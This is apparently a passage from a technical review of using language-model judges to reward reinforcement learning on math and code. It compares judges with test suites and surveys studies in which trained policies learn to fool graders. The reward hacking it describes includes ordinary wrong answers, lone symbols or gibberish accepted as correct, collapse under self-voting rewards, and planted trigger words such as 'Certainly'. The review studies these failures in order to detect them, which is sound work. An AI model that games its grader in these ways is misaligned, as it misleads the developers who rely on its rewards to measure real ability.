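| Qwen3-8B | Code | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Code | 66.5% | 66.3% | not trained |
| Qwen3-4B | Math | 83.1% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Math | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Math | 85.5% | 87.5% | not trained |

Without training, tools made both Qwen judges worse on code and made no difference to Gemini. After training, the 8B judge gained 8.5 points on code and 13.8 on math over the same model without tools. The 4B judge gained far more on code, but it had started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this improvement came from the training rather than the tools, so Xu and colleagues also trained judges on the same data with code execution turned off. Compared with these, the judges with tools were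 more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, and slightly less accurate on chat and safety. RRM-32B, a larger judge that cannot run code, still scored higher on the code pairs, at 76.3%.

Tools help most when a requirement translates directly into a short program. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 letter O's. The trained judge used code to count 58 O's in one response and 60 in the other, and found that the second contained lowercase letters. The plain Qwen3-8B counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and picked the wrong response. Mathematical arguments seldom translate so directly into a program. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a judge with two parts, one that follows a solution forward from its premises and one that works back from the conclusion to check whether it meets the problem's conditions. Both can use code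 for calculations, but the model decides how to divide the argument into steps.

### Comparing verdicts with official tests

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a judge can replace a test suite. It uses 900 programs, written by five models and five human programmers, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The judge had to accept or reject each program. It could write and run its own tests but had no access to the official tests or to a correct solution. Deng and colleagues also trained a judge called Arbiter from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table gives results on the harder problems.

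| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 64.6% | 47.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with tools | 65.3% | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Arbiter, with tools | 84.5% | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 90.8% | 91.4% | 80.5% |

Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 67% accurate. Arbiter was much more accurate, but it rejected a third of the correct programs, and about one in six of the programs it accepted was wrong. GPT-5.5 did better on all three measures without running any code, but its output costs 29 cents per program, compared with about half a cent for Arbiter.

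Untrained tool use worked better here than in Xu and colleagues' study. On the easier problems, tools alone raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 66.4% to 85.6%. On the harder ones, they raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.7% to 77.6%.

Deng and colleagues also used Arbiter to choose among 64 programs per problem, all written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, a random choice was correct 66.2% of the time, Arbiter's choice 82.6%, and a choice based on the official verdicts 86.3%. On the harder OJBench, the figures were 28.9%, 43.6% and 50.0%. With one review per program, Arbiter therefore achieved about 82% of the improvement over random choice that the official verdicts gave on the first benchmark, and 70% on the second.

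*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a model to help select among candidate programs by searching for inputs on which two of them give different outputs. This search doesn't require knowing the right output, but a difference doesn't show which program is wrong.

### What the judge still decides

The median example shows how a judge that can run code can still be wrong. Program A mishandles even-length lists, but it returns the right output for [7], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 5, 5, 9]. A judge that runs it on only those inputs has real evidence for the wrong conclusion that the program is correct.

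A judge may also stop running code. In one training run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts, and its average tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the judge could get most of the reward by guessing "reject". Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on new problems stayed between 56% and 58%. For Arbiter, they made most of the reward for a rejection depend on the judge providing an input that breaks the program.

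A judge can pick the right input and still expect the wrong output. After reading Program A, it might decide that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 3. Program A would then pass and Program B, which correctly returns 2.5, would fail. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy program and fails on the corrected version. They gave 11 models buggy and fixed versions of real Java methods, and found that the buggy versions led to more misguided tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug. One method should have treated two text objects with the same contents as equal, even if their types differed. The buggy version returned false, and a model wrote a test that expected false. The models did better when they first described the intended behavior and then wrote the tests from that description alone. Leaving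 the code in the prompt next to the description removed most of the benefit.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many faults a model's tests catch when the same model wrote the program. Tests written after the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the study excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, but the 25% suggests that hiding the program solves only part of the problem. A model that misunderstood the task while programming can misunderstand it the same way while testing.

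Model-written tests can reject correct programs too. According to *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), many such tests failed on HumanEval's own code because they expected the wrong output. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, including repairs to real software, and ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. On the code tasks, they accepted an average of 40% of the valid solutions.

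Most of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In GRPO, such a checker only makes the task useless for training. A checker that rejects only some valid solutions does more harm. For the web framework Django, the model designed a checker for repairs to one file, and it rejected valid repairs to another. The model had tested the checker only with a repair to the first file, so the tests passed.

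Finally, the judge can misread its evidence or ignore it. Program B returns 7.0 for the list [7], and a judge comparing that with "7" could wrongly call it a failure. Three competitive programmers audited 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses and found 65 incorrect. In 37 of these, Arbiter claimed a bug in a program that had full marks on the official tests, and no valid input confirmed the claim. In another 21, it discussed how a program would behave when run, although the program did not compile.

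### Which part of the verdict is a check

A good test suite for the median task includes the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and the expected answer 2.5. Its author chooses both before seeing any response, so a response's wording can't influence either choice. The suite also applies the same tests to every response in a GRPO group. A judge that invents new tests each time may give two equally wrong programs different scores because it tried an input that exposes the error on only one of them.

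But a judge can read a program and design a test for its weakness. One Olympiad program with full marks used zero to mean that no minimum had been set, although zero was also a valid minimum. Arbiter found this flaw and wrote a three-line input on which the program wrongly reported that no solution existed. None of the official tests exposed it.

If the judge runs Program A on [1, 2, 3, 4] and gets 3, nobody has to take that output on trust. But the claim that the program should have returned 2.5 is still the judge's opinion unless something outside the judge confirms it. Deng and colleagues used an external program to check that each input was legal and to compare the candidate's output with that of a correct solution. A rejection confirmed this way is as well founded as a failed test.

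Acceptance can't be confirmed in the same way, because failing to find a bug doesn't prove that there is none. Before accepting one correct Olympiad program, Arbiter compared it with a slow, simple solution on 100,000 random inputs, found no difference, and timed it on a large case. This is strong evidence, and more than many test suites provide. But Arbiter also wrote the simple solution and chose how to generate the inputs, so if it had misread the problem in the same way as the program's author, the two programs could have agreed on wrong answers for all 100,000 inputs.

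## What happens when a model is trained against a judge?

If a judge accepts some kind of wrong answer during training, the update makes the model more likely to produce that kind, so the judge grades more such answers. Its false positive rate can therefore climb even though nobody has changed the judge. This doesn't happen when a judge grades a fixed set of answers, because its mistakes have no effect on those answers.

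*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) argues that pass/fail test results were a noisy reward for code because some problems had too few tests to cover every case. DeepSeek instead trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores as the reward. This worked better than using the raw results on two in-house sets of LeetCode problems.

The DeepSeek-R1 team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain the reward model. The R1 paper in *Nature* (2025) describes a run in which the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. In R1's final training stage, the team used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

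The two decisions may be compatible. A reward model that has learned from many test results can fill gaps in a limited test suite, and a short run may end before the policy finds the reward model's mistakes. Controlled comparisons give clearer evidence because they train the same policy on the same problems and change only the source of the reward.

### A judge in place of the answer key

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. In most runs, the reward came from a judge model with frozen parameters. The judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and had to output an immediate verdict on whether the final answer was correct. In the control runs, the reward came from comparing the final answer with the reference. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter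 policy, which solved 61% of the held-out problems before training.

| Source of reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 65% | no judge |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 78% → 99% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. The reference answers helped modestly, adding 5.4 points in a separate measurement on 500 problems.

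The comparison is less clear for the 0.5B policy, because training with the reference answers gave no detectable gain either. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the policy's accuracy still fell from 33% to 2%, and by then the judge was accepting almost every answer.

The training logs would have looked more encouraging. The accuracy of the sampled answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang checked four of these 11 pairings and found that most of the increase came from the policy's random samples moving closer to the answers it already gave when it took the most likely token at every step. Training with the reference answers had the same early effect, so rising accuracy in the logs does not prove that the policy can solve more problems.

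The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. One problem asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. With its threshold set to accept 80% of the right answers before training, that judge accepted 22% of the policy's wrong answers at that point and 54% near the end.

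These judges had at most 8 billion parameters and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The training also did not penalize drift from the starting model. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. A much stronger judge would probably catch the bad addition.

### Mistakes that fool other judges too

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether stronger or unrelated judges would catch the errors that a policy learns. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer in each pair was one the judge had accepted. Zhou also switched off the policy's reasoning and made it answer in a short fixed format, which kept its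 accuracy low.

After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy fell from 21% to 20%. Zhou then repeated the training with the same data and algorithm, but treated answers that matched the reference as the preferred ones. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

The gap at the end of the first experiment could reach 74 points only because the policy got four problems in five wrong. A judge can only overrate wrong answers, so the gap can't be large when the policy is usually right. When the policy reasoned before answering and solved 76% to 88% of the problems, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The outcome also depends partly on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs.

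Zhou then gave the Qwen policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before the policy's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

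Averaged over three runs, the unanimous panel ended up accepting 65% of the wrong answers. When the panel itself was used as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward either, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. One would expect this because errors are correlated between models, but training also selects for the errors that the judges share.

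Making the judge solve the problem did work. Chen and colleagues model a reference-free judge as comparing the response with its own solution, but judges don't necessarily do this. Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, solves 93% of these problems, so if it compared answers with its own, it could accept at most 7% of the wrong ones. When Zhou told it to recompute the answer independently, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. With a reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the response, the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout training.

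Having the judge solve the problem first requires a judge that is better at the task than the policy. Zhou created that advantage by switching off the policy's reasoning, but on harder tasks the judge may not have it. In a test on code, committing to a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because most of the smaller model's own programs were wrong. In the math runs, the solving judge stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

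The code test used selection instead of training. For each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs and picked the one it judged best. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate on unit tests widened from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Searching more programs mostly turned up ones that looked right to the judge but failed the tests, and a policy searches far more than 16 programs during training.

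### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Some methods do without a judge's verdict and base the reward on the policy's own behavior. With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers each problem many times, and its most common final answer, which is only a guess, replaces the reference answer. An ordinary answer matcher then gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it.

Training a model on its own majority votes can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses per problem, once using the majority answer as the correct one and once using the true answer. On two of three training sets, the best scores were about equal. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, the two runs improved at the same rate until the majority-vote run peaked at around 400 to 600 steps. Its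 accuracy then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving.

After the collapse, the policy wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because responses that always agree always match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three more Qwen models trained with majority voting.

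Before it fails, majority-vote training works even though it rewards wrong answers whenever the majority is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at the whole batch. Each update combines the signals from hundreds of problems, and a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the measured change in the policy's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still increased the chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

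In this account, the effect of the errors depends on whether they push the policy in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. At the start of training, the estimated cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-answer update was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they measured. Reversing 20% of the true labels at random left it at about 1. But when they reversed the same share by a rule that applied to every problem, penalizing long correct responses and rewarding short incorrect ones, the cosine dropped to 0.29.

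A judge that favors the same sort of response on every problem makes errors of this second kind. This bias can be small at first, though. The cosine was 0.98 for an off-the-shelf reward model.

Rewarding majority-vote answers gave the policy a good direction at each step, but it was not equivalent to rewarding true answers. It mainly taught the policy to give its usual answer more often. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers to MATH-500 problems had risen by 24 points with majority votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

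The result also depends on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only Qwen models with extra pre-training on mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. They extended the benefit to a Llama model only by first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. Self-certainty, which rewards a model for being confident about each next token, led to collapse in every setting they tested.

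Confidence rewards are appealing for code because voting is awkward when two correct programs can look completely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four of them with unit tests, training a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on 6,753 programming problems. The model trained on the best confidence reward was briefly ahead, peaking at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, while the model trained on unit tests reached 15.4% at step 100. But scores with all four confidence rewards then leveled off or declined, and the model trained on self-certainty was down to 9.3% by step 200.

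With confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, compared with about 5,300 under the test reward. The policy had learned to give short answers, which leave a model fewer occasions to be unsure, and had dropped the long reasoning that hard problems need. Jin and colleagues also tried confidence rewards as a warm-up before training with tests and found no significant benefit.

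Voting may be more useful for proposing an answer than for confirming it. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the policy's votes select a candidate answer, and a verifier built on Lean then checks whether it is right.

### Judges that see the reference answer

A judge scores math responses more accurately when it has a correct reference. *ExpRL* (2026) measured how often a judge's scores misplaced math responses on a calibration test. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 17.8% with the correct reference, 39.2% with none, and 50.4% with a wrong one. On LiveCodeBench, the reference made little difference, perhaps because the judge inferred what the program did from the code and the problem statement.

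In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied what reference-based judges add to an answer matcher in training. They first measured the matchers' errors against GPT-4o's verdicts, after confirming that these agreed closely with human ones. On a strong reasoning model's responses to problems from four math datasets, three popular matchers had a precision of about 99% or more. The simplest, which mainly compares strings, had an average recall of only 86%. Hugging Face's matcher, which can parse mathematical notation, reached about 93% but still rejected correct answers such as 45° where the reference was π/4. Recall was lower for stronger policies, which solve harder problems and write their answers in more varied forms.

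To recover correct answers that the Hugging Face matcher rejected, Huang and colleagues built a cascade in which the matcher grades every response and a judge regrades only the rejected ones. The first judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been trained to grade. Adding it raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6% on responses to the DeepScaleR problems they used for training.

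They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, changing only the grader. The average score on six math benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the matcher alone and 57.3 with the cascade. The judge increased training time by about a quarter, and training longer with the matcher alone did not close the gap. This is the best evidence here in favor of a judge, but the judge's role was narrow because it had the answer key and a reliable checker had already handled most of the responses.

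To improve the judge, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 20,000 examples of its own grading, keeping only verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers that the matcher had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when used in training, it did worse than the original judge. At around 450 steps, the reward from the cascade rose sharply, while the score based on GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 responses did not, and later fell steeply. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6, barely above the matcher alone.

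The policy had learned to output a single stray character or a long string of gibberish, either of which could pass the judge. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with only a symbol. In its reasoning, the judge took 0.3 from the reference answer in its prompt, described the symbol as a set containing that number, and accepted the set as equivalent to the number.

The same judge also failed on two other training sets. On the Skywork-OR1 math problems, training with it gave an average score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the matcher alone. On a set of general science questions, where the matcher accepted less than half of the right answers, the policy trained with the judge scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its starting score. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect, since another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, beat the matcher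 on all three sets by 2 to 4 points.

Huang and colleagues then tested judges on 13 types of artificial attack, all worthless answers that a judge should reject. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of them on average, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning. Larger models did better, but not consistently. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%, while its math-specialized version accepted 12.0%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that many judges had high false positive rates on near-empty answers, even though they could see the reference answer.

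The two xVerify models, which output a verdict without reasoning first, were the most resistant judges in the attack tests, accepting at most 0.4% of the attacks. Huang and colleagues put the larger one, with 3 billion parameters, into the cascade and trained against it for 550 steps. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7% with no collapse. They suggest that an attacker can steer written reasoning, as with the imaginary set, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text.

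Skipping the reasoning can't fully explain xVerify's resistance, because Wang's judges also gave verdicts without reasoning and the policies fooled them thoroughly. Those judges had no reference answer and no training as graders, while xVerify had both and ran after a matcher. xVerify was also twice the size of the judge that failed, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of its resistance came from skipping the reasoning.

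### Why accuracy on fixed answers is not enough

A test on fixed answers would not have predicted the collapse. On the DeepScaleR responses, the cascade had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 96.8% with the original judge, and 98.3% and 97.3% with the fine-tuned one. But when Huang and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, the policy reached a higher average score with the original judge than with the matcher alone, and it collapsed with the fine-tuned judge.

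A judge's measured accuracy weights each mistake by how often it comes up in the test sample. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain useless answer, but the policy produces it only once in 10,000 responses. The flaw will hardly affect the judge's measured accuracy. Now suppose the policy tries a problem it can't solve, and one of its 16 responses happens to be that answer. A checker would give all 16 a zero, and the group would give GRPO no training signal. The judge gives the useless answer a 1 and the others a 0, so the useless answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get about −0.26 each. The update makes the answer more common, later groups contain more of it, and it may soon turn up on problems that the policy could have solved.

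Zhou's data show how far a policy's answers can move from what a judge has seen. After self-play, all three families of judges accepted the policy's wrong answers on 255 problems where they had not all accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of those problems, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

Across Wang's 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start still tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. But the estimate is imprecise, and judges with similar starting scores could later differ widely in how many wrong answers they accepted. Against the 0.5B policy, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B started with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83 and accepted 28% and 27% of the wrong answers. Late in training, they accepted 76% and 89%. Wang also looked for a better predictor among other statistics available before training, but the one that had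 looked most promising did no better than the AUC on three new judges.

Attack tests like Huang and colleagues' come closer to what a policy does, but they can also mislead. The original 1.5B judge accepted 12.3% of the attacks, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the judge's flaws. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same judge.

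The more dependable approach is to check for exploitation during training with a grader that doesn't affect the reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and Zhou used reference answers withheld from the judge. Shafayat and colleagues recommend a small set of problems with known answers, so that developers can stop a majority-vote run at its peak. When a checker already exists for the math or code task, this adds little work because the checker only has to grade a sample of the responses. If the judge's reward rises and the checker's pass rate doesn't, the policy is probably learning to exploit the judge.

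## How much grading error can training tolerate?

Huang and colleagues' policy collapsed when trained against a grader with 98.3% precision, while majority-vote training improved several policies even though many of its rewards were wrong. So there is no single error rate at which training fails. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that depend on what the policy writes can stop or reverse it.

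### Random errors

Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, regardless of how the answers are written. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its expected reward is

$$E[r] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With a perfect grader, the expected reward is p. Random errors reduce its slope in p from 1 to 1 − a − b, which is called Youden's index, or J. As long as a + b is below 1, J is positive and solving more problems earns more reward. When a + b equals 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the reward carries no information about correctness. Above 1, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

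GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + Jp$$

where q is the share of responses the grader accepts. Take a policy that solves 25% of its problems and a grader with a = b = 0.1. The grader accepts 30% of the responses, and the gap is 0.8 ÷ 0.458, or about 1.75. With a perfect grader it would be 1 ÷ 0.433, or about 2.31. The noisy gap is therefore about 76% of the clean one. Collecting more samples can make up for this, and here the policy would need roughly 75% more responses to get an equally reliable update.

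The mix of false positives and false negatives also matters. With J still at 0.8, the gap falls to 71% of the clean one if all the errors are false positives, but only to 87% if they are all false negatives. For a policy that solves 75% of its problems, the two figures swap. False positives therefore do more damage on hard problems, where most responses are wrong, and false negatives on easy ones.

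Rad and colleagues used the formula to model a whole training run. In their model, wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Noise that doesn't change the sign of J affects only how long this takes. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

But the delay can be long. According to the model, doubling the training time late in training cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter if there are no false negatives, but only to a half if there are some. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policies scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. They also point out that a penalty for drifting from the starting model changes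 the prediction, because the policy then settles at a level that depends on J. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with noisy rewards, varying the number of responses per problem, and found that extra computation did not close the gap in accuracy.

### Noise added to math and code rewards

The most optimistic result comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards on a random share of math questions. According to a survey by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. The survey also reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so the formula alone doesn't predict how much noise a given model can tolerate.

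Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated false positives and false negatives separately in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, the team measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based matcher, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a model judge. If those errors were random and the policy solved 25% of the problems, the matcher would preserve 93% of the advantage gap that error-free grading creates between correct and incorrect answers, and the judge would preserve 44%.

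Cai and colleagues also tried to correct for the errors mathematically. If a grader's error rates are known, its average verdict is a for a wrong answer and a + J for a right one, so subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J restores averages of 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.1, an accepted answer would count as 1.125 and a rejected one as −0.125. This correction has to be applied after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. A second version needs only the false negative rate, which a small judge can estimate during training by rechecking some of the matcher's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real graders, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain matcher. *Noise-corrected GRPO* develops a similar correction. In its experiments, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although part of the loss may come from an unusual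 training setup.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share passed. In some runs, they corrupted 10% of the test results in different ways. In others, they replaced the tests with a judge that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The table shows the average test score on 90 other problems after training, always measured by running the tests.

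| Source of reward | Runs | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 0.487 |
| Unit tests | 4 | 0.884 |
| Tests, reversed for a whole group of responses at a time | 6 | 0.883 |
| Tests, reversed for single responses | 2 | 0.863 |
| Tests, reversed one result at a time | 2 | 0.852 |
| Judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 0.869 |
| Judge, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.652 |

Reversing whole groups did little harm at rates up to 30%. The average of two late measurements was within 1 point of the clean result at 20% and 2 points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40% on, the scores dropped substantially.

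Reversing the rewards for a whole group is a mild error because it only changes the sign of every advantage. If it happens 10% of the time, the average update is 80% of the clean one and points the same way. Reversing the rewards for single responses also scrambles the ranking within a group, which may explain the lower scores. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so rewards reversed in one pass would usually be correct in the next. But a judge that misinterprets a problem will probably make the same grading error in every pass.

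The two runs with model judges bear most directly on whether a model can replace tests. The policy trained with the 30B judge scored within 2 points of the one trained with tests. With the 4B judge, the policy peaked early at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the correct results in their own policies' code, but the 4B judge had lower precision. The comparison can't establish that lower precision caused the worse result, because each judge was used in only one run and the two policies wrote different code.

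### Errors that repeat the policy's own mistakes

A wrong answer key makes the same error every time. Suppose the key for a problem gives 31 when the answer is 41. A matcher then rejects every correct response, so b = 1, and accepts the share m of wrong responses that also give 31. For this problem J is −m, and the policy learns to answer 31. The more natural the mistake, the larger m is and the more strongly training favors 31. A judge without a reference can have the same effect if it makes the same mistake as the policy when solving the problem.

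Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys of this kind. Researchers had previously trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and still seen large gains. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the matcher had missed an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, and a matcher and GPT-5 to look for equivalent forms. They removed the problems whose keys turned out to be right, which were 16.4% of the data, and kept 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

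After training on this cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of competition-style problems than after training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with its own wrong answers than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those answers. With one attempt per problem, it still did slightly better than before training, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems. When the answer key was random numbers, training left the model below its starting level.

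Losses ranged from about 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100% wrong keys. "Destructive" is a strong word for the smallest of these losses, which is close to what Plesner and colleagues found for random noise. With half of the keys wrong, none of five alternatives to standard GRPO consistently improved results, including Cai and colleagues' correction, which was given the true error rates.

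Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes made by people. In 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected 372 faulty ones (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. That error rate is far higher than one would expect from a good checker on contest problems.

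### Errors the policy can trigger

The most dangerous errors are the ones the policy can produce whenever it likes. Suppose the grader accepts honest attempts with probability q, and accepts some empty answer, such as a lone punctuation mark, with probability s. If the policy gives the empty answer a share ε of the time, its expected reward is

$$E[r] = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon s = q + \varepsilon\,(s-q)$$

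If s is greater than q, every increase in ε raises the reward, so the reward is highest at ε = 1, where the policy never attempts the problem and its accuracy is zero.

In the earlier example, the grader accepts 30% of honest attempts, so an empty answer that it accepts half the time gets more reward than trying. If the policy learns to solve more problems, honest attempts can get more reward than that empty answer, because q rises with p. But q can never exceed 1 − b, which is 0.9 in the example, so an empty answer that the grader accepts 95% of the time would get more reward than a policy that solves every problem.

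Such a flaw can still be too rare to show up in an accuracy test. If one in 10,000 of the policy's responses is the empty answer, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. But a training run that samples 512 responses per step, as DeepSeek-R1's main run did, would include one about every 20 steps.

The derivation shows which behavior earns the most reward, but a policy may never learn it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting faults in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another any response containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

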